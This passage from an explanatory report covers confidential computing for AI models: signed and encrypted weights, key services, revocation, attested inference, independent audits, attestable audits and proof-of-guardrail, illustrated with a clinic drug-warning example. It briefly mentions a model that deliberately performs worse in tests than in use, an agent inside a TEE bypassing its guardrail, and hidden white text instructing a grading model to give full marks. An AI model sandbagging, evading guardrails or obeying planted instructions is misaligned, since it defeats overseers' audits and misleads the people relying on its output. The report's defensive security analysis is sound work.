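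These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The later date would probably apply to the drug-warning model if the clinics were in the EU, because software of this kind usually counts as a medical device. Providers of general-purpose models already have to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. The clinic chain could read the base model's summary, but it contains no cryptographic evidence.

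The Act doesn't require hardware attestation or let an attestation replace any of the documents. Its preamble mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that parties can train a model without sharing raw data, as one way to protect personal information. Confidential computing fits this description, but the preamble creates no legal duty or exemption. The IETF also quotes two official definitions of "attestation", one for signed hardware measurements and another for a statement that a product meets its requirements, so a regulation that requires an attestation may require only the statement.

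Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that verifiable inventories would help companies comply with the Act. This is plausible because an auditor can check a signed record faster than a written description. But they don't report any regulator accepting such an inventory, and a provider would still have to explain in words why its data were suitable.

### How many models have signatures

Model signing is recent. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS signing library in April 2025, in partnership with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, making NGC the first major hub to offer signed models. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the catalog's website. An attacker who controlled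 that site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so users should keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or another source.

OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Developers would not have to sign models themselves, but an attacker who uploaded a malicious model from a stolen account might also get a valid signature. The signature would cover only the model that arrived at the hub, which may differ from the one that left the training machine.

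The available figures for Hugging Face are old and cover signed commits, which identify who changed a repository, rather than OMS signatures, which cover a finished model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the website's own label to tell whether a signature was valid. Users could not have relied on that label after a break-in like the one in July 2026, because the intruders might have changed it.

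## How can weights be given to a deployer who must not copy them?

A signature lets the clinic chain check the weights it downloads, but it doesn't stop the chain from copying them. To prevent copying, the developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved program in a TEE on the chain's servers. The clinics can then use the model but can't read its weights. Google already offers Gemini models on customers' machines with this kind of protection. How well this protection works depends largely on who controls the key, and it doesn't stop a deployer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

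### Why weights leave the developer's servers

Developers of frontier models usually keep the weights on machines they control and sell access to the models. Customers must then send their data to those machines, which many hospitals, banks and governments are unwilling to do. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for on-premises models gives a financial reason for running models on-premises: a company that uses a model heavily may prefer a predictable bill to a charge for every request. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are looking to open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that never lets its weights leave its own machines may lose these customers.

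Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer may want to rent a cloud company's machines without sharing the model with that company, or place the model in small data centers near its users to reduce delays. Some customers also insist on a sovereign cloud, which keeps a country's data and computing within its legal borders.

A contract can forbid copying, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it once the weights have left its data center, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out. The 15 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model fit on a memory stick. Copying them leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer may never find out. A contract also doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the clinic chain, or a government that orders a cloud operator to hand over its files.

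### Encrypted weights and a generic loader

The June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic contains a reference design for running a model on somebody else's machine. In the hospital example, it would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the description of the model's architecture. The encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because they are useless without the key.
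2. The clinic chain starts a TEE that contains a program called a loader. The loader's only connection to the outside is a fixed channel to a helper program on the same machine, which fetches the encrypted files and passes messages along.
3. The loader sends an attestation to a key service. If the service recognizes the loader's measurement, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can open it.
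4. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads the model and starts answering questions.

The same loader works with many models, so the developer rarely has to change it and auditors don't have to start again with every release. But the loader has both the readable weights and a connection to the outside, so one careless logging function could leak the whole model.

Envelope encryption, the usual method for large files, uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. The loader sends the encrypted data key to the service along with its attestation, and the service decrypts the data key and returns it. A thief who has copied everything in storage still needs the service to decrypt the data key. The service can log each request, which helps the developer notice illicit ones. For especially dangerous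 models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when an approved loader needs to start.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar project with Tinfoil. The project packs the weights into an encrypted container image, the format companies already use to distribute cloud software. The developer checks the TEE's attestation before releasing the key, and the user checks it before sending any data. Red Hat presented this as exploratory work, not a supported product.

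The host is ideally placed to attack the loader because every message passes through the host's machine. It can send malformed data to try to trigger a bug, or impersonate the key service if the loader doesn't check certificates properly.

### Who could steal the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Place | Who could decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
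| The cloud operator's own key service, in the developer's account | The cloud operator, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account | Few, because such services often support TEEs already |
| A machine belonging to the developer | A dishonest employee, or an intruder who finds a flaw in the service | The developer has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly |
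| Inside the TEE, next to the loader | Someone who breaks the TEE or the software in it | The key has to survive restarts |

The cloud operator's key service is the most convenient option and the least secure. An attacker who steals the password to the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, for example, doesn't have to attack the TEE. They can find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the key service's policy and use the service to decrypt the file. The cloud operator could also bypass the policy, even though one reason for using a TEE was to keep the weights from the operator.

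Moving the service to the developer's own machine removes the cloud operator from the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it also eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy. That claim seems too strong, because an intruder or employee with enough access to the machine could still change its software. A mistake in checking attestations would be just as damaging, because the service would then give the key to a fake loader. Requests also have to cross the internet, and the developer must secure that connection.

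With the third option, the TEE generates the key, and the key never leaves it. No administrator holds a copy, so an attacker has to defeat the TEE itself. However, some TEEs have no secure permanent storage. The key then exists only in the TEE's encrypted memory, so the TEE has to run all the time, and after a power failure the developer would presumably have to deliver the weights again.

### Conditions that travel with the weights

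In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE presented the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for agreeing on who may decrypt a model. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the approved serving software and the hardware evidence that software must supply. The builder (the developer in the hospital example) and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign these conditions. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature, so one document covers where the weights came from and who may decrypt them.

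As in the key release for the hospital group's records, the key service sends a single-use challenge and encrypts the key with the server's temporary public key. The permission therefore applies to a single launch. If a clinic chain saved the reply and sent it to another server later, that server could not decrypt the key.

The key service also needs its own list of accepted manifests. Otherwise, the clinic chain could write a new manifest for the same weights, approve a modified loader that saves the weights to disk, and sign the manifest with two keys of its own. Both signatures would be valid. In WCM, the key service prevents this by storing the genuine manifest's identity in advance.

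Siddique points out that a function for exporting the weights still works inside the TEE if both parties have approved the program that contains it.

### What OPAQUE tested

According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software were identical across 5,948 files. The results are encouraging for an early design, but they come from the company that created the design.

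Outsiders can run a much more limited public demonstration, which puts the key service and the protected server in one ordinary Python program, with invented attestations and a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's two runs, the key service released the placeholder when given the approved measurement and withheld it when given a different one. This shows that the program handles those two inputs correctly, but it doesn't test whether any hardware keeps a secret.

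The public test suite contains 91 cases, all of which pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the behavior of the running model and the records of models derived from it. But the processor evidence used in the tests traces back to invented root certificates instead of Intel's or AMD's, and the suite doesn't check cryptographic evidence from GPUs. Since nearly every large model runs on GPUs, a developer would have to test that part on the machines it plans to use. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

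If an attacker extracts a key from a chip, even a perfect implementation would accept attestations forged with that key. OPAQUE refers to research on such physical attacks but does not claim to have solved the problem.

### Revoking access to a loaded model

Withdrawing a key immediately affects only servers that don't have it yet. A server already running the model has used the key to decrypt the weights, which remain readable in protected memory. WCM therefore requires the serving program to renew its permission at an agreed interval. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe its key.

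Suppose the interval is 24 hours and the developer cancels the clinic chain's license at noon on Monday. New launches fail from that moment, but a running model may continue until its next renewal, which could be as late as noon on Tuesday. A one-hour interval would stop it within an hour, but then any failure of the key service that lasted more than an hour would switch off the clinics' drug warnings.

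The program has to wipe the key and also erase the decrypted weights from the memory of the processor and the GPU. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that a production system has erased anything. The developer can't easily check from outside, because when the renewals stop, the program may have wiped its memory or somebody may have unplugged the network cable. Leftover weights do little harm while the TEE works, because the hardware still stops the host from reading them.

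The program also needs a trustworthy clock. An operator who could hold the clock back could keep the model running past its deadline, much as the operator of Google's key service could delay the expiry of its keys. The developer could instead limit the number of answers between renewals, which requires no clock. Restarting the program wouldn't bypass the limit, because the program must request the key again at each launch.

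Revocation is especially useful when an old loader has a security flaw. If the key service still accepts version 1 after the developer has released a corrected version 2, the clinic chain can start version 1, exploit the flaw and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (enclave is another word for a TEE). Removing version 1's measurement from the policy blocks the attack, unless someone has already carried it out.

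Once somebody has copied the weights in readable form, revocation cannot take them back. Encrypted copies are a smaller but lasting risk, because a thief can keep them for years in case the key leaks or better computers break the encryption.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a detailed design for others to build from, for running proprietary models on customers' machines. The architecture, last updated on June 1, 2026, covers inference in a CVM with a GPU in confidential mode. It includes an implementation with the security company Fortanix for both AMD and Intel processors.

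The developer builds and signs the image for the CVM, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer's platform operator sets up the machine and starts the CVM. A key-release authority checks the attestation of the processor, the GPU and the software. If the clinic chain used this design, it would decide which patient files went in, where the answers went and what anyone could log. The developer would see the files or the answers only if the chain allowed it.

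According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator in this arrangement can't read the weights with its usual administrative tools, even if it controls the hypervisor, the storage and the network. The operator can still switch the machine off, so the developer has to trust it to keep the service available. The architecture also doesn't protect against flaws in the inference program, an application that logs patient files, a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority, side channels or physical attacks.

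The last few exclusions matter more here than in a cloud company's data center, because the party the developer distrusts owns the building. The key service adds to the problem, because in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* the developer places its keys and release conditions in a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting anyone but the model's owner run the key service if only software rules protect it, since whoever runs it could decrypt the weights. The customer's key service would therefore need protected hardware of its own, such as a TEE or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys).

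NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes training and fine-tuning, so a clinic chain that wanted to adapt the sealed model to its own patients would need another design or have to ask the developer to do it. *Scope* also excludes guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests, so the developer would have to add these to the image.

The same design exists for companies that run their programs in containers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* puts each group of containers in a small CVM, and a key service outside the CVM releases the key. NVIDIA has a separate configuration for large developers that prefer to rent whole machines and administer them themselves. It keeps out the owner of the building but not the developer's own administrators. This could suit a developer that rents a foreign data center and trusts its own staff more than the local operator.

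### Frontier models on customers' machines

Google has gone furthest, with Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in a customer's building. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version, which has no connection to the outside, and available in preview on the connected version. The first users included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI. In a statement on Google Cloud, an NVIDIA vice president described the platform as combining Gemini with Blackwell GPUs and confidential computing.

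The two versions pose different risks to the weights. Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies, while the connected version can run on the customer's own. When Google supplies the hardware, it has some control over what is inside the machine before it arrives. In April 2026, Google offered its latest Gemini Flash models, again as a preview, to connected customers with Blackwell GPUs. A month later, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with confidential computing, the clearest example of a frontier model sealed on a machine its developer doesn't own.

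Other developers are less far along, or have published less:

| Developer | What it has announced | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers, with NVIDIA's confidential computing | Preview in May 2026 |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | Its latest models on Dell servers, with the same protection | Planned in May 2026, later listed by NVIDIA as a use of its technology |
| Deepgram | Voice models with Fortanix, for regulated industries | Listed by NVIDIA, but not a frontier language model |
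| Anthropic | Frontier AI on customers' premises, with Amazon's cloud division | Announced in December 2026 |

The entries for SpaceXAI and Deepgram come from NVIDIA's promotional page, which doesn't show how many customers use them. Wheatley (2026) reported the Anthropic launch on December 2 in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. An on-premises launch doesn't necessarily mean that a TEE protects the weights, because a supplier can also keep control by installing and running the machines itself.

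Many companies avoid the problem by choosing open models. Dell's catalog includes versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, whose weights are public, so their developers don't need to prevent copying. According to NVIDIA, a Dell survey found that 67% of AI workloads run outside the cloud, on customers' premises, personal devices or rented space. Dell sells servers for such workloads, and the figure doesn't show how many customers would pay for a model whose weights they can't copy.

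### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize what it asks of TEEs at the top two, which RAND recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. Those levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. Products that follow NVIDIA's reference architecture as written would not reach them:

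| What levels 4 and 5 ask for | NVIDIA's reference architecture |
|---|---|
| The TEE has protections against physical attacks | Excludes physical attacks and side channels |
| The TEE generates the key for the weights and stores it | The developer puts its keys in a separate key service |
| The code is fixed in advance, audited and signed | The image is signed and measured, but an outside audit is optional |

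Customers could meet the third requirement today by insisting on an audit. Meeting the second would mean moving the key service into the TEE, which is difficult but possible. The first depends on the chip makers, even with WCM, which relies on the same chips.

At level 5, RAND also recommends a team of experts that continuously searches for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights. That would include the TEE's hardware and firmware, parts of which are secret, so an outside team could examine them only with the manufacturer's help.

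A developer may also need to protect such weights before it ships them. If it trained the model on ordinary servers, those servers held readable copies, and a thief would probably attack them before trying a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a TEE, so that even the developer's staff never see the weights, or securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready. Pretraining a frontier model inside TEEs is still too slow, so only the second method is practical for such models for now.

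Most deployers are not nation-states. The Confidential Computing Consortium says it aims to make attacks by a machine's owner uneconomic, not impossible. The clinic chain would need specialist skills and equipment to open its own server and extract a key, and would risk a lawsuit for a model it could license. Sealed weights are reasonable protection in that situation, but much weaker if a foreign intelligence service wants the model and the machine is in that service's own country.

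### Copying a model through its answers

A deployer can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it requires neither the key nor the weights. The US government issued an advisory about it in September 2026. The imitation is usually best on the kinds of questions the deployer asked, but that may be all a clinic chain needs from a model that checks prescriptions.

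Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defenses against model extraction among the developer's requirements, but a TEE can't provide them, because extraction uses the answers the customer has paid for. Running the model on the customer's premises may even make distillation harder to detect. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can look for accounts that send millions of systematic questions, but in NVIDIA's architecture the developer doesn't see the questions.

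The best defense is to build limits into the serving program. The program could count its answers, stop after an agreed number, and report the count in its renewal message without revealing what anyone asked. Such limits only slow a patient deployer down. Suppose the clinics need 20,000 answers a day and the limit is 30,000, to allow for busy days. The chain could use the spare 10,000 a day to question the model systematically and collect 3.65 million extra answers a year, and it could train an imitation on the ordinary answers too. Beyond these limits, the developer has to rely on the contract, although it may be able to recognize an imitation that the chain sells openly.

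### A model that its host can't inspect

The isolation that protects the developer also restricts the clinic chain's security staff. They can't scan the CVM's memory or attach their usual monitoring tools to the software inside, which the developer wrote. NVIDIA's protections don't cover a malicious image from the developer. Such an image could collect patient files or try to attack the rest of the clinics' network.

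The clinic chain still controls the network around the machine. It can allow connections only to its own applications, so that even a malicious image can't send the files out. But if the key service is on the developer's premises, the chain has to allow that connection too. The CVM's messages to the service are encrypted, so the chain can't see whether a renewal request also contains a patient's file. Putting the key service in the clinics' own building would solve this, but would move the developer's key closer to the people the developer distrusts.

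An audit of the loader lets the clinic chain confirm what a renewal request contains without reading the encrypted message, provided the source code is public and the build is reproducible. NVIDIA says the parties do not need unrestricted access to each other's source code, but accepts that customers may want source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds when the software handles sensitive data. The clinic chain has good reason to insist on such checks because its data includes patient files.

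Auditing the loader doesn't show how the model behaves, because the behavior comes from the weights. The clinic chain can test a sealed model with as many questions as it likes, but it can't inspect the weights for signs of a backdoor, as it could with an open model. The two sides could agree on an analysis program that runs inside a TEE, examines the weights and releases only its findings. The developer would have to approve each program in advance, since a program that can read the weights could also leak them.

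## How can users and auditors check the model being served?

Suppose the clinic chain pays a provider to run the drug-warning model. The clinics send patient files to the provider and get warnings back, but nothing in a warning shows which model produced it. The provider could be using a cheaper model or a compressed version of the right one, and an employee could be reading the patients' files.

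Tinfoil (2026) notes in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* that customers often see the same model score differently at different providers, and sometimes at the same provider over time. The provider may have quantized the model, limited how much text the model can take into account during busy hours, or made a mistake in the settings. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells a remedy, but providers do have an incentive to compress models, since doing so saves them money on every answer.

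### Checking before sending

In attested inference, a client program on the customer's computer checks the server's attestation before sending any data, much as a key broker checks one before releasing a key. The program then encrypts the patient's file with the public key in the attestation, so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE also encrypts its answer before sending it back.

This limits who can read the file, but it doesn't identify the model. A server loads the weights from disk after it starts, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them. Tinfoil solves this by splitting the weights into 4 KB blocks and combining the blocks' hashes in a Merkle tree. It puts the root hash in a configuration file and that file's hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement does cover. A Linux component called dm-verity then checks each block against the tree as the server reads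 it. If a block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the tree enlarges the file by:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

This agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. Reading the weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check, but the model runs at full speed once it is in GPU memory. PAL\*M hashed the whole model for every answer, which roughly tripled the response time. In return, its evidence covers one question and its answer, while Tinfoil's covers the server.

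Anyone can download the same version of a public model from Hugging Face and compute its root. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the tree and disk image for the 554 GB Kimi K2 model. Customers can't compute the root of a proprietary model themselves, but they can check whether it has changed from one day to the next.

### Three services

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted and Tinfoil's service are for companies and software developers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a consumer service for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Apple extended the service to Google's data centers in 2026 (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*).

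| Service | What the company publishes | What the client checks | Does the evidence cover the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Source code and signed lists of expected measurements | On AMD, the processor's evidence; on Intel, a token from Intel's verifier | The documentation doesn't name them |
| Tinfoil | Source code of security-critical parts, expected measurements and the weights' root hash | The evidence of a router, which checks the model's server | Yes |
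| Apple | Software in the form the servers run, and some source code | Whether the server's software is in a public log | The 2026 announcement doesn't mention them |

Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal of preventing the cloud operator, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading a customer's prompts during inference. The client installs a list of expected measurements only if the list has a valid Sigstore signature. On AMD machines, the client relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU. The measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the rules for containers and the "inference workload", which may or may not include the model's weights. A customer who cares about the exact model could ask Cohere whether loading different weights would change the attestation evidence.

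Tinfoil's client checks a router that runs in its own TEE, and the router checks the servers that run the models. A table in the router's code links each model's name to a public repository, so Tinfoil can't change the table without changing the router's measurement. But the router accepts whatever the repository's latest release specifies. If Tinfoil released a compressed model under the old name, the router would accept it. The release would appear in a public log, but the client's standard checks would not stop the clinic chain's requests. To accept only one root hash, the chain would have to read the router's list of current releases itself and compare the hash in the published configuration with the one it expects.

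The router also sends billing records to Tinfoil. These include token counts, times and the customer's account key, but no prompts or answers, which customers can confirm in the source code.

Apple's design also hides the user's identity. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, explains that the phone sends its request through an independent relay, so Apple's servers receive the relay's internet address instead of the user's. A blind signature lets the phone prove that it is authorized to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. An attacker who took over one server would therefore struggle to steer a chosen person's requests to it. Mortensen, who sells a competing service, adds that the same anonymity makes it hard to bill individual customers.

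Apple promised in 2024 to publish every software image it uses in production. According to the text of the promise, as reproduced by the German technology site ComputerBase, Apple can publish an image up to 90 days after adding it to the log, so phones may rely on software that no outsider has examined yet. Apple has also released a security guide and a virtual laboratory for researchers, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

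*OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Apple both operates the service and makes the chips that attest to it. The expansion to Google's data centers partly addresses this. Those servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, and Apple requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the hardware, which lets it detect a machine that doesn't belong. But Apple alone still decides which software its phones accept, and it planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

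### What independent reviewers found

Detailed reviews are available for two similar services, from Meta and Google. Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages in TEEs built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta commissioned two reviews, which found 21 and 28 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The longer list, in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates eight problems as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of them:

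| Problem | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the measurement | A Meta insider could make it run malicious code | Strict checks on the settings |
| The measurement omitted tables that describe the hardware | The hypervisor could invent a device that reads protected memory | A bootloader that verifies the tables |
| The client believed the firmware version in the report | A machine with old, vulnerable firmware could pass as up to date | The client reads the version from AMD's certificate |
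| The attestation contained no fresh random number | Someone who broke into one TEE could reuse its attestation and keys on a fake server | A random number from each connection |

In all four cases, the attestation would have passed the client's checks. The other high-severity problems included servers that never checked their GPUs' attestation and an image that outsiders couldn't reproduce. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed and explained why.

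Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to the way Meta built the service rather than to TEEs themselves, and expects other services to have similar ones. The clinic chain should therefore ask its provider for an independent review as well as a valid attestation, and find out which problems the provider has not fixed.

Google's Private AI Compute extends the AI features of Pixel phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 100-person-day review by the security company NCC Group. The reviewers found that the phone didn't check the server's attestation. The phone encrypted its request with a fixed public key, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after they had checked its attestation.

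This arrangement protects users well against a rogue administrator, but Google as an organization could approve a modified server, and the phone wouldn't detect it. Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power over the data unavoidable because Google also makes the AI chips. That is true of the chips, but a phone could at least expose a change in the server's software by comparing it with a public log. Google published hashes of its server programs and said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. The review's most notable findings included a timing leak in the relay that might identify users, which the reviewers rated hard to exploit. They did not examine the underlying AMD platform.

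### A secret test of a secret model

Even if the clinic chain knows exactly which model it is using, it still needs to know whether the model is any good. An outside auditor could test it, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test in a TEE that both sides have checked. Their design has three parts:

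1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the test machine, a TEE compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions. The developer can skip this part.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted weights to the TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The program runs in a sandbox, so it can't tamper with the hashes. It outputs only a combined result.
3. **Use.** A TEE that serves the model to users downloads the audit record and refuses to run weights whose hash doesn't match. It signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the audit result.

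The signed record has this form:

audit = signature(hash of weights, hash of test program, hash of questions, result)

The record goes into a transparency log. Users can't read the test, so they depend on the regulator, which agrees with the auditor beforehand on the program and the questions.

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on general knowledge, summarization and its handling of toxic requests. Each test used 500 prompts. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. For comparison, Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed one on a GPU:

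| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, one GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of the test in a TEE as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the unprotected four-core machine. By the table's prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test of one million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the TEE, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

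Most of this cost comes from the lack of a GPU, so it is a poor guide to what an audit would cost now. Schnabl and colleagues expected an audit on a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test. PAL\*M has since run attested evaluations on such a GPU, where attestation took less than 12% of the running time.

Even with better hardware, everyone would have to trust the maker of the TEE, which in the prototype is Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' TEEs and let each user choose which result to believe, but then a flaw in any one TEE could expose the weights and the questions. The audit also can't detect a model that deliberately performs worse in tests than in use, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues mention, so the TEE would sign that model's misleading score.

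### Proof that a guardrail ran

An operator can advertise a guardrail (a filter that blocks unsafe requests, answers or actions) and then switch it off to save time or money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for users to check that the guardrail ran while the operator keeps the rest of the system secret.

A public program containing the guardrail starts in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the operator's private agent, an AI system that can use tools such as web search, and passes every message through the guardrail. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user checks that the measurement matches the public code.

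The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. They changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was still only 19 cents an hour instead of one.

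Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest operator can also practice getting around it. The private agent is another risk because the measurement doesn't cover it. If the agent could run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to written instructions.

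Their experiment also has a gap because Llama Guard ran on an external service, outside the TEE, that the public program contacted over the internet. The attestation shows that the program asked this service to check the message, but not which model the service used, so the user faces the original problem again. Running the guardrail's model on an attested server would close the gap.

### A record for appeals

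Someone who challenges a decision needs evidence about that specific decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for public agencies to provide it when they use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. But an applicant who appeals wants to know that the agency applied the approved rules to the proposal as submitted.

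For each proposal, a TEE would sign a bundle containing the model's output, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, a cleaned version, the full model input and the output. The bundle would also include measurements of the model, scoring rules and prompt template. The agency would publish the approved measurements in a log when it adopts its policy, so it couldn't quietly change the rules after an appeal. This design has no prototype or experimental results.

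The cleaning step removes hidden text, such as white text on a white page telling the model to give full marks. In Bicakci's design, this step runs outside the TEE, so a dishonest employee could delete a strong paragraph from the cleaned version and the TEE would score the altered text. An appeal board can catch this by cleaning the original file again and comparing the hashes of the two cleaned versions, provided the cleaning program always produces the same output from the same file.

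The clinic chain could use a similar bundle to investigate a missed drug warning. It would show whether the text the model received included the patient's allergy and whether somebody edited the warning afterward. Like Bicakci's bundle, it would not show that the model's judgment was sound.

### When a pass stops applying

An audit result belongs to one set of weights, tested with particular questions and settings. Comparing the hash of the weights doesn't reveal every later change:

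| Change after the audit | Does the hash of the original weights reveal it? | What the evidence should also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | Yes | – |
| Adding a separate LoRA file | No | Hash of the added file |
| Quantizing the stored weights | Yes | – |
| Changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | No | Hash of the prompt |
| Changing a tool or guardrail | No | Measurement of the surrounding program |
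| Different results from an outside search engine | No | The search results themselves |

The results from *Attestable Audits* suggest how much such changes can matter. The compressed model scored 51.4% in the TEE, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU, partly because it wasn't compressed and partly because it could take in more text. Llama's published score on the same test is 66.7%, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the five worked examples included in the prompt for that result. Their design lets a provider audit the compressed model and then serve the full one, so the audit results only approximate how the served model would perform. The signed link between the two versions shows where the compressed model came from, but doesn't show that they behave alike.

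Services can record more than the model's weights. NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's transparency proofs for both its TEE images and the prompts its models receive. An auditor could likewise include the system prompt, the tools' code and the guardrail in the signed audit record. The clinic chain's client could then refuse any other combination.

Such a strict client would also refuse a server with an urgent security fix, because the fix changes the server's measurement. The parties could agree in advance to require the full safety test only when the weights, prompt, tools or guardrail change, and a shorter test for other software updates. They also need to allow for chance variation in test scores. The compressed model's three scores in the table range from 48.6% to 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's word selection. With a pass mark of 50%, the same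 model would have passed twice and failed once.

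## What happens when the hardware is broken?

Every check in the hospital example relies on the assumption that only a genuine, intact chip can produce that chip's signature. Since 2025, researchers have disproved that assumption for server processors from both Intel and AMD. Some attacks require a few minutes inside the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, and others require only control of its software. Someone who steals a chip's signing key can forge evidence for any program. The hospital group could therefore lose its records to an attacker who has never opened one of the cloud operator's servers.

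### The main attacks

Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 is the older type of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

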